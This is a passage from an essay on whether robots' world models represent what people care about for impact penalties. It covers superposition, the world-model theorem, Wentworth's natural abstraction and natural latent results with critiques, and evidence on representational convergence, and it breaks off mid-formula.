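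Liu and colleagues compared these results with four families of open language models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as $m^{-0.91}$, close to the predicted $m^{-1}$, and they conclude that these models are in the blurred regime. If the same were true of a robot's world model, extra width would sharpen a variable that was already there, which is much better than the variable being absent until the model is wide enough.

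But the language-model result depends on treating each token as a feature. The measured overlaps come from the final layer, which distinguishes between tokens, and the training loss scores every token. Shi and colleagues point out that such measurements do not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. A vase in a living room has no output assigned to it and may not affect the loss at all.

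A feature that the network keeps must also be readable. According to results that Shi and colleagues collect, a single linear map that works for every combination of active features needs a width that grows nearly with the square of the number active at once. A decoder that solves for the active features separately in each case needs a width that grows roughly in proportion to that number. If a busier room activates twice as many features, the linear map needs about four times the width and the decoder about twice. Predicting consequences can require still more width, because for some families of tasks a network needs far more width to compute new features than to store them.

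### Disputes over superposition in 2026

The original case for superposition rested partly on the observation that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. That evidence now looks weaker. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders because neurons seemed too mixed to interpret, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with ordinary neurons as with the features these autoencoders extract.

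In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most neurons have one main function and that the field had misread its classic examples. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes one of these, a neuron that responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it detects pointy objects, since it also fires for cats' faces and pool tables but not for a dobermann's face. He now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the language model GPT-2 XL, compared with the 1.7% he could interpret in 2023.

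For a newer model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates roughly 90%, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this work important but warns that the earlier 1.7% and the new 90% are not directly comparable. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture.

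These findings are more relevant to how to inspect a model than to what it keeps. Shi and colleagues note that a neuron can respond to several things even in a network with spare capacity, so mixed neurons don't prove that a network is short of capacity. A network whose neurons each respond to one thing could still have no neuron for the vase, though if Cammarata is right, designers would find the omission easier to notice.

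### What competence at many goals requires

A theorem supports the claim about breadth. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment. The theorem covers environments with finitely many states, which the agent observes completely, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent is competent if, for every goal, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable.

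Let $P$ be the probability that a given action in one state leads to another given state. Anyone who can set the agent goals and watch its choices can then calculate an estimate $\hat P$ whose error is at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. For example, suppose the agent can press an unreliable lift button many times. It must commit at the start to the door opening either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times, and it succeeds if that outcome occurs. A competent agent commits to the likelier outcome, so raising $r$ until its choice flips reveals how likely the door is to open. This works even if the agent has no explicit model, because its behaviour already contains the information.

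The guarantee is weakest for rare events. With $n = 51$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound for an event with probability 0.5 is about 0.11, which is informative. For an event with probability 0.001, the bound is about 0.0067, nearly seven times the probability itself, so the agent may act as if the event never happens. Lowering the bound to match that probability requires goals with about 2,200 sub-goals, and for an event ten times rarer, the goals must be ten times longer. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent need not learn some low-probability transitions.

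They also prove that an agent that is optimal only for goals one step ahead need not have learned any transition probabilities. But their method for recovering an agent's world model still worked when agents violated its assumptions. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, yet the recovered model was accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals.

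### Variables that no goal depends on

The theorem requires competence at goals about the full state, so it covers a vase only if the vase's condition is part of that state and some goals involve it. Split the state into $u$, which the goals mention, and $v$, the condition of the vase, and suppose that the vase does not affect the rest:

$$P(u',v' \mid u,v,a) = P(u' \mid u,a)\; P(v' \mid u,v,a).$$

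If every goal concerns $u$ alone, the first factor determines the best achievable chance of success. An agent can therefore be optimal while knowing nothing about the second factor, which describes how its actions affect the vase. Longer goals or a lower failure rate would not change this.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state or act partly at random, and shows that fewer and simpler goals are enough. But it adds that an agent whose goals concern only its observations might not need the true probabilities. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, the best behaviour doesn't depend on those probabilities at all.

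Irreversible damage causes a further difficulty. The original theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, and there is no way back from a smashed heirloom. Many of the side effects that matter most are therefore outside its assumptions. (A theorem for such cases may well exist, but this one does not supply it.)

Still, the claim about breadth is plausible for a household robot that must carry out whatever people ask. Requests like "Bring me the blue vase" and "put the brooch back where it was" depend on the variables in question. As requests become more varied, they involve more of the things in the house. The remaining gaps are mostly things nobody thinks to ask for, such as enough oxygen in the air, and events too rare for the bound to cover.

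### Good predictions without the underlying state

Experiments have shown that a model can predict accurately while representing the underlying state poorly. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' paths very accurately. They then trained it further on a small amount of data about the forces acting on the planets. If the network had represented the orbits in Newton's terms, it could easily have generalized from this data. The formula that best described its force predictions was not Newton's law, and it changed from one set of solar systems to another.

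In the same study, a network trained on lists of Othello moves learned to continue games legally. When the researchers trained it further to reconstruct the board, it often produced a board with some pieces wrong but the right set of legal next moves. Boards with the same legal next moves can differ in which moves they allow later, so this network resembles the short-horizon predictor discussed earlier. A transformer can also consult the whole list of moves at every turn, so it loses little by not keeping an accurate board.

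These results concern networks trained on one narrow kind of data, whereas today's large language models have learned Newton's laws from text and can apply them. The tests also measured how a network generalises after further training, which is stricter than checking whether a probe can find the board. Still, the results show that low prediction error does not establish that a model tracks the state.

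For *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024), an influential early test, Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video models of several sizes on simple simulated scenes of moving and colliding shapes. The models did almost perfectly on scenes like those in training. On new combinations of familiar objects, raising the number of combinations in training from 6 to 60 cut the share of videos that people judged abnormal from 67% to 10%. But larger models and more data did not fix the errors for speeds and sizes outside the training range.

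When the models had to extrapolate, they seemed to copy the most similar training example, matching colour first, then size, then speed, and shape last. A model that had seen only red balls and blue squares could turn a blue ball into a square. This is a concern for impact penalties, because damage often changes an object's shape but not its colour.

Video models have improved a great deal since then. Google DeepMind reported in August 2025 that its interactive model Genie 3 kept worlds largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory of about a minute. That is long enough to keep track of a vase while the robot turns around, but not while it does a longer task in another room.

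Some of the old faults persist. In *From Generation to Simulation*, a survey of 200 works up to June 2026, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe objects that appear or disappear without cause, shapes that drift over long sequences, and identical actions that have different consequences at different times. They attribute these faults to models learning how scenes in the training data usually look rather than the laws that govern them. For an impact penalty, such faults would add false differences between the forecasts with and without the action, which could hide a small real difference.

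The survey also found that only 6 of 163 world model implementations let other software query the state of individual objects or physical parameters while the model was running. The rest may well contain that information, but a designer would have to train a probe to extract it. Wang and colleagues call the lack of a query interface the most neglected shortcoming in the field and say it is common to all the main designs.

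### Where more scale stops helping

Scale helps most when a variable is missing because the model was too small or its training data contained too few examples. It helps much less when representing the variable doesn't reduce the training loss. In the quantization model, the data needed to learn a skill is $\tau/p$, so no amount of data is enough when $p$ is zero. A larger model gets further down the list of skills, but knowledge that never reduces the loss isn't on the list. Pendharkar's unpredictable patch was such a case, and a much larger latent state barely helped.

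Changing the training targets can reduce the amount of data a network needs. Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 300 numbers and their English names. It correctly named only 61.7% of numbers with a gap of zeros, such as 3002, because the training set had few of them. A network of the same design named 89.0% correctly when it was also trained on extra targets derived from a program for naming numbers. But somebody had to write that program, just as somebody had to know that temperature mattered for the wax.

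A larger model can't recover what no sensor registers. A penalty based on distance in the latent state may also become less effective at preventing side effects as the model improves. Suppose that crossing a room changes 1% of the latent variables, and that breaking a vase on the way changes one more, all by the same amount. In a model with 100 variables, the trip changes one, so breaking the vase doubles the squared distance. In a model with 10,000 variables, the trip changes 100, so breaking the vase adds only 1%. Both models represent the vase equally well, but in the larger one, a penalty weight low enough to let the robot cross the room does less to deter it from breaking the vase.

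### The rest of the system grows too

An optimist can answer that, along with larger world models, robots will get more cameras and touch sensors, longer memories, and other models that check their plans. A thermal camera would have solved the wax problem, and a longer memory would help a robot tell an heirloom from its copy.

Better ways of checking could help even with an indifferent objective. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting the model implicit in a capable agent's behaviour and using it for safety. The extracted model gets more accurate as the agent gets better at long-term goals, so this would be most useful in the cases that worry people most. However, the method works by setting goals about particular states, so someone must first be able to specify the state of the vase.

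A large language model could do some of that specifying. Before the robot clears a room, the language model could inspect the images and list things people might mind losing. It would draw on general knowledge of what people value, which does improve with scale, and no designer would have to think of brooches in advance.

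## What the natural abstraction hypothesis claims and what has been proved

A list of things people might mind losing helps a robot only if the robot's model represents them. The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect that it will, because it claims that the structure of the world would lead a robot and its owner to much the same summaries. Designers would then not have to choose what the encoder keeps. *Convergence of abstractions*, a research group's account of its work, describes a larger possible benefit. If the environment determines abstractions, designers might be able to build a fairly simple optimiser around an AI's own representation of human values, though the group says this is far from a sufficient plan for safety.

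The alignment researcher John Wentworth has done most to develop the hypothesis. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he divides it into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains everything about it that matters far away.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
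- Convergence: a wide variety of learners come to use roughly the same summaries.

A gear, for example, consists of a huge number of vibrating atoms, but the rest of the gearbox depends only on the gear's angle of rotation. "Far away" can mean distant in space or time, as long as enough noise lies in between to wipe out the details. Wentworth regards the first two claims as empirical and the third as more mathematical. He planned to simulate physical systems in detail, compute what matters at a distance, and check whether the result was small and recognisable. He eventually wanted to build a "thermometer for abstractions", an algorithm that finds the natural summaries in any environment.

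An impact penalty needs all three claims to hold for each thing it is meant to protect. Abstractability gives no reason for any summary to include a vase's condition unless that condition has effects far away. Even then, the robot still has to learn the summary that people use.

Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) point out in *Natural Abstractions* that the argument also needs the summaries to be clearly separate from one another. One learner might track a gear's rotation speed $\omega$ and another its temperature $\tau$, but a third could track only the blend $a\omega + b\tau$, for any numbers $a$ and $b$. Wentworth thinks natural abstractions form a roughly discrete set, which would exclude most blends. A penalty computed from a blend could miss a change in speed that a change in temperature cancels out.

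### Information at a distance

One of Wentworth's early results on the subject takes its name from the party game in which people pass a message along a line by whispering. In *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), he treats the whole world as such a line. Let $M_0$ be the original message and $M_n$ the version that the $n$-th person hears. Each person hears only the previous whisper, so information about the original can never increase:

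$$I(M_0;M_1) \ge I(M_0;M_2) \ge I(M_0;M_3) \ge \dots \ge 0.$$

A quantity that never rises and never drops below zero must approach a limit. After enough steps, each further step therefore loses almost no information.

Suppose the message is a single yes or no, equally likely to be either, and each person mishears it 10% of the time. The first listener has 0.53 bits of information about the original, and the tenth has only 0.008. But if the message is a word and everyone preserves its length exactly, the last listener still knows the length. Over long distances, information tends to disappear unless every step conserves it.

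Wentworth calls the quantity that carries the surviving information a deterministic constraint, because its value stays the same from one step to the next. In a sealed box of gas, collisions soon scramble all information about where each molecule was. Only the energy, the number of molecules and the volume, which stay constant, remain useful for long-term prediction.

The constraint may hold only in the limit, which matters for anything that people copy. Wentworth's example starts with a piece of string. Someone cuts two new pieces to match it, each with an independent error of standard deviation $\sigma$, and throws the original away. They then cut two new pieces to match each of those, and so on. After 16 rounds there are 65,536 pieces, and a typical piece is off by $4\sigma$. But round $n$ changes the average length by an error with variance of only $\sigma^2/2^n$, and these variances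 add up to

$$\sigma^2\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots\right) = \sigma^2.$$

The average of all the pieces is therefore off by only about $\sigma$, no matter how many rounds there are. Similarly, many photographs and stories may together preserve information about a family heirloom even if no single one is reliable.

The theorem proves less than this may suggest. A reader commenting on the post called the mathematics "pretty tautological". The conserved quantity can be the probability distribution over original messages given the current one, $P(M_0 \mid M_n)$, which by definition contains all the information the current message carries about the original. The proof does not show that this quantity is small. If every step preserved the whole message, the theorem would still apply, and the conserved quantity would contain the whole message.

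Chan, Lang and Jenner add that the limit of large distances is the wrong place to look for abstractions. A gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. Most useful abstractions matter at moderate distances, such as a few feet, as does nearly everything a household robot could damage.

### When two models must share a variable

The Telephone Theorem requires someone to choose the sequence of layers through which information passes. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a result that needs only two parts of the world and two agents, Alice and Bob. Each agent has a probabilistic model of the same environment, and each model uses latent variables to explain what the agent observes. Temperature is one example of a latent variable, and a world model's latent state can be another.

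Call the two parts of the world $X_1$ and $X_2$. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on this division and assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in the two parts. Their latent variables may be completely different. The theorem rests on two conditions:

- Mediation: a latent variable $\Lambda$ explains everything that the two parts have in common, so they are independent once $\Lambda$ is known:

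$$P(X_1,X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out a variable $\Lambda'$, so there are functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ with

$$\Lambda' = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium very nearly does. It can be measured from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once it is known, the molecules in one chunk give almost no further information about those in a distant chunk.

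Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. The proof for the exact case is short. Fix a value $\lambda$ of the mediator, and let $p$ be the probability that $\Lambda'$ then has some particular value $v$. Because $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are always equal, the probability that both equal $v$ is also $p$. But mediation makes them independent, so this probability is $p \times p$. Hence

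$$p = p^2,$$

and $p$ must be 0 or 1. Once the mediator is known, nothing about $\Lambda'$ remains uncertain.

If Alice's latent variable is natural, it is redundant, so every mediator Bob might use determines it. Bob's model therefore contains the information in Alice's variable, however strange the rest of his model is. A natural latent is thus the smallest possible mediator, and any two natural latents over the same parts contain the same information.

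The converse also holds. Bob could use all of $X_1$ or all of $X_2$ as his latent variable, since the two parts are trivially independent once either is fully known. A variable that is certain to be in Bob's model must therefore be recoverable from each part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

### How much error the guarantee tolerates

Exact natural latents are rare, because they require some function of one part to equal some function of the other with certainty. Suppose two sensors each report whether the heating is on, and each is wrong 10% of the time. Either sensor alone leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the heating, so the heating's state is far from redundant. With 11 independent sensors on each side, a majority vote on either side is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000, and the uncertainty falls below 0.004 bits. More independent records of a variable bring it closer to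 being an exact natural latent.

For two parts, Wentworth and Lorell show that the mediator leaves at most

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

bits of uncertainty about the redundant variable. Here $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ is how much information the two parts still share once the mediator is known, and $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ is the largest uncertainty that either part alone leaves about $\Lambda'$.

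The worked example is a coin of unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. The batches are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. Both batches usually have the same majority side, and the uncertainty about one batch's majority given the other batch is 0.058 bits. The theorem therefore guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

That is a good guarantee for a majority that could easily go either way, but it would be worthless for a rare event. The condition of the rarely broken vase in the earlier example carries only about 0.011 bits, so a model with no information about it would already satisfy a bound of 0.12 bits. To guarantee that the model keeps any information about the vase, the errors would have to total less than 0.011 bits, which would require much more accurate records of its condition than of the coin. The theorem is robust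 to approximation, as Wentworth and Lorell say, but the error it tolerates is measured in bits, and many side effects involve very few bits.

### A ring in a drawer

An exact example shows what the theorem leaves out. Take three independent yes-or-no variables, each as likely to be yes as no. $T$ is whether the heating is on, $R$ is whether a ring is in a bedroom drawer, and $N$ is whether there is a newspaper on the kitchen table. The heating warms both rooms, so the two parts of the house are

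$$X_1 = (T,R), \qquad X_2 = (T,N).$$

$T$ is a natural latent because it can be determined from either room, and the ring and the newspaper are independent given $T$. Every mediator must therefore contain $T$. But $R$ is absent from the kitchen and independent of $T$, so a model can represent everything the two rooms have in common without any information about the ring.

| Latent variable | Mediates? | Readable from each room? | Contains the ring? |
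|---|---|---|---|
| $T$ | Yes | Yes | No |
| $(T,R)$ | Yes | No | Yes |
| $(T,R,N)$ | Yes | No | Yes |
| $R$ | No | No | Yes |

If the robot's latent state is $T$ alone, throwing the ring away doesn't change that state, so an impact penalty computed from it doesn't change either. But the theorem only sets a minimum on what a mediator contains, and $(T,R)$ is also a mediator, so the robot can also remember the ring. If it also has to predict what the drawer looks like, it has a reason to keep $R$, but that reason comes from its training objective rather than the theorem.

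Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a system with limited bandwidth will often represent natural latents, because they are the smallest variables that let it predict one part of its environment from another. This is plausible, and it means that such a system may leave out the ring. A model that has only one bit for predicting one room from the other does best if it uses that bit for $T$.

The same reasoning makes the difference between types and instances precise. In another of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone rolls a die of unknown bias 1,000 times. The first 500 rolls and the second 500 give nearly the same estimate of the bias, so the bias is approximately a natural latent. The result of the 17th roll is not, because the second 500 rolls provide no information about it beyond what the bias provides. How easily vases break is like the bias, because we can learn it from recordings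 of any large group of homes, while whether the vase in a particular house is broken is like the result of a single roll.

### Where one part ends and the next begins

A defender of the hypothesis can object that the ring is left out only because of how this example divides the house. Suppose the two parts are the left and right halves of the drawer, and the ring lies across the middle. Each half then shows part of the ring, so its presence is redundant, and any model that explains how the halves are related must include it. In general, an object large enough to appear in several patches of an image is a candidate for a natural latent over those patches, but a ring that covers one pixel is not.

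The parts can also be separated in time. Wentworth and Lorell consider systems in which some features almost certainly persist while everything else gets scrambled, and they expect the persistent features to form a natural latent between the earlier and later states. If $X_1$ is the house this morning and $X_2$ is the house this evening, a ring that stays in its drawer and a vase that stays on its shelf are in both. The natural latent would therefore seem to include the variables an impact penalty needs.

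The difficulty is that every scratch on the floor persists as well. Suppose $K$ independent yes-or-no details last from morning to evening, each equally likely to be yes or no, and the latent state can hold only $B$ bits. It can explain at most $B$ bits of what the two times have in common, so the mediation error is at least

$$\epsilon_{\text{med}} \ge K - B.$$

If the latent state is even one bit too small, the upper bound on uncertainty about the ring is at least one bit, which is as much as there was to begin with. The bound then guarantees nothing about any individual detail, although the model may still represent nearly all of them.

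The theorem applies to models that account for everything two parts of the world share, so it doesn't refute the argument from compression, which concerns models that fall short of this. A JEPA model also may not satisfy the theorem's other assumption, that both agents assign the same probabilities to what they observe, because it is trained to predict its own latent states.

### What critics found missing in 2023

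Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote out full proofs of two of Wentworth's theorems, including the Telephone Theorem. They also pointed out that no theorem had shown that varied learners converge on the same abstractions, that abstractions form a discrete set, or that the summaries are small. Wentworth had written that abstractability was "basically proven", although he had yet to address the size of the summary. Chan, Lang and Jenner replied that its size was the point of the claim. Wentworth later conceded that he had been overexcited and that constraints like those in his theorem need not be low-dimensional.

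He also agreed with them about representation. Information theory doesn't account for how hard a variable is to extract. An encoder could in principle apply a scrambling function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to undo. The scrambled state would still contain all the information about the vase, but no probe could find it, and distances between scrambled states would be useless for an impact penalty.

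The two sides still disagree about the choice of variables. The critics give the example of two particles that are always on the same side of a line, so that the side can be inferred from the position of either one. A physicist could equally describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. The side can then be inferred only from the centre of mass, so the redundancy is gone. Wentworth answers that physical influences travel between neighbouring places, which strongly favours one way of dividing the world. This helps with particles in separate places, but the critics doubt that it settles the matter, since physicists find the centre-of-mass description reasonable too. For the ring, locality also leaves open whether the parts should be rooms, drawers or pixels.

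There had also been no major experiments nearly two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis. He replied that he ran experiments when they helped him find the right theory, and was not trying to produce defensible evidence for others. He said that an attempt to calculate natural abstractions in Conway's Game of Life basically failed, while a version for an image-generating network worked quite well. He did not publish either experiment in detail.

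The 2025 theorem addresses part of this critique. Its proof is complete, it applies to finite parts of the world, and it has explicit error bounds. But the agents must agree in advance on how to divide the world into parts, and the result still concerns only information, regardless of how it is represented. It also doesn't show which learners will learn a latent variable that mediates. Few people work on these gaps. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* puts the field at one to ten full-time researchers, though it also lists related theories, including Sam Eisenstat's condensation, a theory of concepts.

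### Similar worlds or similar learners

Harwood (2024), in *Abstractions are not Natural*, argues that systems share abstractions almost entirely because the systems are alike. A robot with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue. A system with unlimited memory can store the right action for every situation, so it needs no abstractions. Harwood thinks that once the hypothesis requires similar sensors, environments, constraints and goals, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems learn identical things.

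His main example is a game on a grid of 36 black or white pixels, where a player moves a cursor and flips pixels. One player scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. Another scores points for white pixels around the rim and black ones in the inner square. If both have to use short programs, the first will probably develop the categories "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "middle". The players have the same world, sensors and memory limits but divide the grid differently.

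Wentworth accepts that learners need similar environments to converge on the same abstractions, but not that they need similar goals. He says that if systems with different goals or constraints failed to converge, that would be among the clearest evidence against his hypothesis. He also requires that their training reward general capabilities and that they acquire them. Different sensors then matter less. For example, people can't see infrared or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. Narrower systems learn only a subset of the available abstractions. A system could do without abstractions altogether, but it would need an enormous amount of computation or data.

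On this reading, Harwood's game is too simple to be a counterexample, since neither player needs general capabilities. Another reader of his essay points out that if both players used the same board, each would have to learn the other's categories to predict its moves. The definition of a natural latent supports this. Suppose an observer sees a finished board but doesn't know which player produced it. The observer can tell from either the left or the right half, and can then work out the rest of the board. The player's goal is therefore a natural latent, although nothing about an untouched grid of random pixels makes "top half" special.

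Under Wentworth's condition, the hypothesis predicts that a household robot with broad abilities will represent what people represent, but it no longer predicts this for a world model trained on a few chores. The prediction then depends largely on the same breadth of goals as the argument from scale. Harwood's point about sensors also applies fully at present, as the wax on the hotplate showed. People learned about infrared by building instruments, and a kitchen robot has only the cameras it came with.

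### Shortcuts

Even if natural abstractions exist and would help, AI systems may not learn enough of them, a worry of Charlie Steiner's that Chan, Lang and Jenner mention. One possible reason is gradient starvation, in which learning one feature that solves a problem removes the training signal for the others.

With the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, the training signal for each feature is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. At the start, $p$ is about 0.5. If a shortcut raises it to 0.99, the signal for every other feature falls to a fiftieth of its initial size. The network may then take a very long time to learn the better feature, or never learn it.

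Wentworth's definition partly accounts for this objection. He calls an abstraction "natural" if systems shaped by local selection, such as evolved animals or networks trained by gradual adjustment, would converge on it. Excluding abstractions that such a process can't reach protects the hypothesis from the objection, but it also makes it harder to tell in advance which abstractions are natural. A review of the 2023 critique similarly complains that the theory needs a fuller account of what can be learned from realistic amounts of data and computation.

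Shortcuts are a particular danger for redundant variables because many different signals carry the same information about them. A model could track whether the heating is on through the warmth of the rooms or through a small indicator light. The two always agree in the training data, so either satisfies the training objective. A model that tracks the light may represent the heating as off if the robot later hangs a towel over the light, or as still on if the robot breaks the radiator but leaves the light on. The equality $f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ holds in the data the model has observed, but an agent's actions can break it.

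### Who chooses the scale

A philosophical objection from 2026 is that natural latents may depend on the observer, even though the theorems about them hold. Thermodynamics is supposed to be the best case for observer-independence. Wentworth holds that a gas's energy, particle count and volume summarise everything useful about its future motion, whether the observer is a human, an alien or a superintelligence. According to the objection, getting from molecules to temperature requires coarse-graining, which means deciding which microscopic states to treat as the same, and different observers could decide differently. It also requires an assumption about the low entropy of the early universe, which does not follow from the laws of motion.

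The gas example does depend on scale in this way. For a simple gas, a temperature estimate from $N$ molecules has a relative error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{3N}}.$$

Estimating a gas's temperature from a chunk of a million molecules gives an error of 0.08%, compared with 82% from a single molecule. Temperature is therefore nearly redundant across large chunks and not at all redundant across single molecules. For a given chunk size, whether temperature is redundant is a fact about the gas, but the theorem doesn't determine the chunk size.

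According to the same objection, today's AI systems resemble one another because they learn from photographs, text and code that people made at a human scale with human instruments. More datasets of this kind would broaden what the systems have in common without making it independent of people. How closely trained networks resemble one another has to be measured, but if this explanation is right, it weakens the claim that any intelligence would share human concepts more than it weakens the case for using those concepts in a home. A robot that learns from household video sees rooms at roughly the scale people do. It would be less likely to share human concepts for things at other scales, such as mould spreading inside a wall or oxygen running low.

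### Which variables the theory covers

The theory gives the strongest reason to expect a variable in a robot's model when several parts of the world each carry accurate information about it and the model has to explain how those parts are related. Heating qualifies because its effects can be observed in every room. A fire that spreads heat, smoke and noise through a house also qualifies, as does a flood that soaks two floors. Large side effects tend to qualify because an event with distant consequences leaves evidence in many places. So do the general facts that vases break and that people treasure heirlooms, since evidence of them appears in homes and texts everywhere.

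At the other extreme, a ring missing from a closed drawer changes nothing in the next room, and the only other record of it may be its owner's memory. The same is true of a letter that one person has read, or the way someone has arranged a desk. Small disturbances that noise soon erases also fall outside the theory, even if someone minded them at the time. A model may represent any of these for other reasons, but the theorems don't guarantee that it will.

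Whether people's values mostly concern variables of the first kind is a separate question. An object can also move from one kind to the other. If the owner wears the ring every day, appears with it in photographs and mentions it to the robot, many parts of the house will contain information about it, and a model that explains those parts must include the ring.

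## How far trained models converge on the same representation

The theorems on natural latents do not establish whether trained networks end up with the same summaries. The best-known evidence that they do comes from work on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that neural networks approach one common representation of the world as they grow and train on more data, whether they learn from images, text or sound. Its name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, as a photograph and its caption might be two shadows of the same thing.

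Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, and compared which items each model represented as similar. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its similarities matched those of the vision models. If this trend continued, a robot that learned from video would come to represent a home much as a language model trained on human writing does.

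### Counting shared neighbours

Latent states from different models have different numbers of dimensions, so there is no direct way to compare them coordinate by coordinate. Huh and colleagues instead compared which items each model places close together. Let $N_k^A(i)$ be the $k$ items nearest to item $i$ in model A, and $N_k^B(i)$ the same for model B. With $n$ items, the agreement score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

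$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

Identical lists give a score of 1. Two unrelated models score $k/(n-1)$ on average, which is about 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,024 items.

The score depends heavily on what else is in the set. Suppose that there are four captioned pictures, of a blue vase, a white vase, a dog and a cat, and that each model picks one nearest neighbour. Both models pair the vases and both pair the animals, so the score is 1. Now add a blue jug and a white jug for the models to choose from. The image model goes by colour and the text model by the kind of object:

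| Picture | Both models, before | Image model, after | Text model, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue vase | White vase | Blue jug | White vase |
| White vase | Blue vase | White jug | Blue vase |
| Dog | Cat | Cat | Cat |
| Cat | Dog | Dog | Dog |

The score for the original four pictures falls to 0.5, although neither model has changed. The models' nearest neighbours for the vases matched before only because the set contained no closer pictures. If we compare three nearest neighbours instead of one, the models' lists for each vase match again, because both contain the other vase and the two jugs.

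### Fifteen million pictures

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in real models. They kept the original 1,024 captioned pictures as queries, but used an image model and a text model to search for neighbours in a much larger set.

| Size of the set | Agreement, 10 neighbours | Agreement, 1 neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

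Most of the remaining matches in the larger sets were near-duplicates that the researchers' filter had missed, such as the same picture with the crop shifted by a few pixels. Pairs of image models and pairs of text models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger sets, so a larger set does not cause the same fall for every pair of models.

Agreement between image and text models stayed stable as the set grew when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the set's size. In a set of 15 million, that means 150,000 neighbours per picture, enough to cover a broad category. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

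One possible explanation is that captions leave out details. A test of this used Google's Gemini to describe each picture in a standard image collection in up to 500 words. Agreement rose with the length of the description but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. At that point, the correlation between an image model's distances and a text model's distances was only 51–58% of the correlation between two image models. Within a single category, such as one breed of dog, the figure was 77–85%. Image and text models therefore share some fine structure as well as broad categories.

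The link with capability has also come into question. When Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, the newer ones no longer followed the earlier trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge, though the trend partly continued on tests closer to ordinary text prediction. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute much of this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and agreement with an image model was 0.46 with short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful human descriptions. It was still 0.59 after they cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so the quality of captions seems to matter more than their length.

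That is good evidence that the trend continues, but only for coarse agreement, since it is based on 10 nearest neighbours among 1,024 pictures. Even on this coarse measure, the best scores for separately trained image and text models were a little above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind.

### How size inflates similarity

A second problem affects measures that compare everything at once. The most common is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. For each model, it takes the full table $K$ of similarities between every pair of items, adjusts the table so that its rows average zero, and computes

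$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle K_A, K_B\rangle}{\|K_A\|\,\|K_B\|},$$

which is 1 when the two tables are proportional. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that this score rises with the size of the models even if they have nothing in common.

Part of the increase comes from width, the number of dimensions in the latent state. With a limited number of items, any two dimensions are slightly correlated by chance, and wider models have more pairs of dimensions. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average score under random pairing as

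$$\frac{\sqrt{p_A\,p_B}}{n-1},$$

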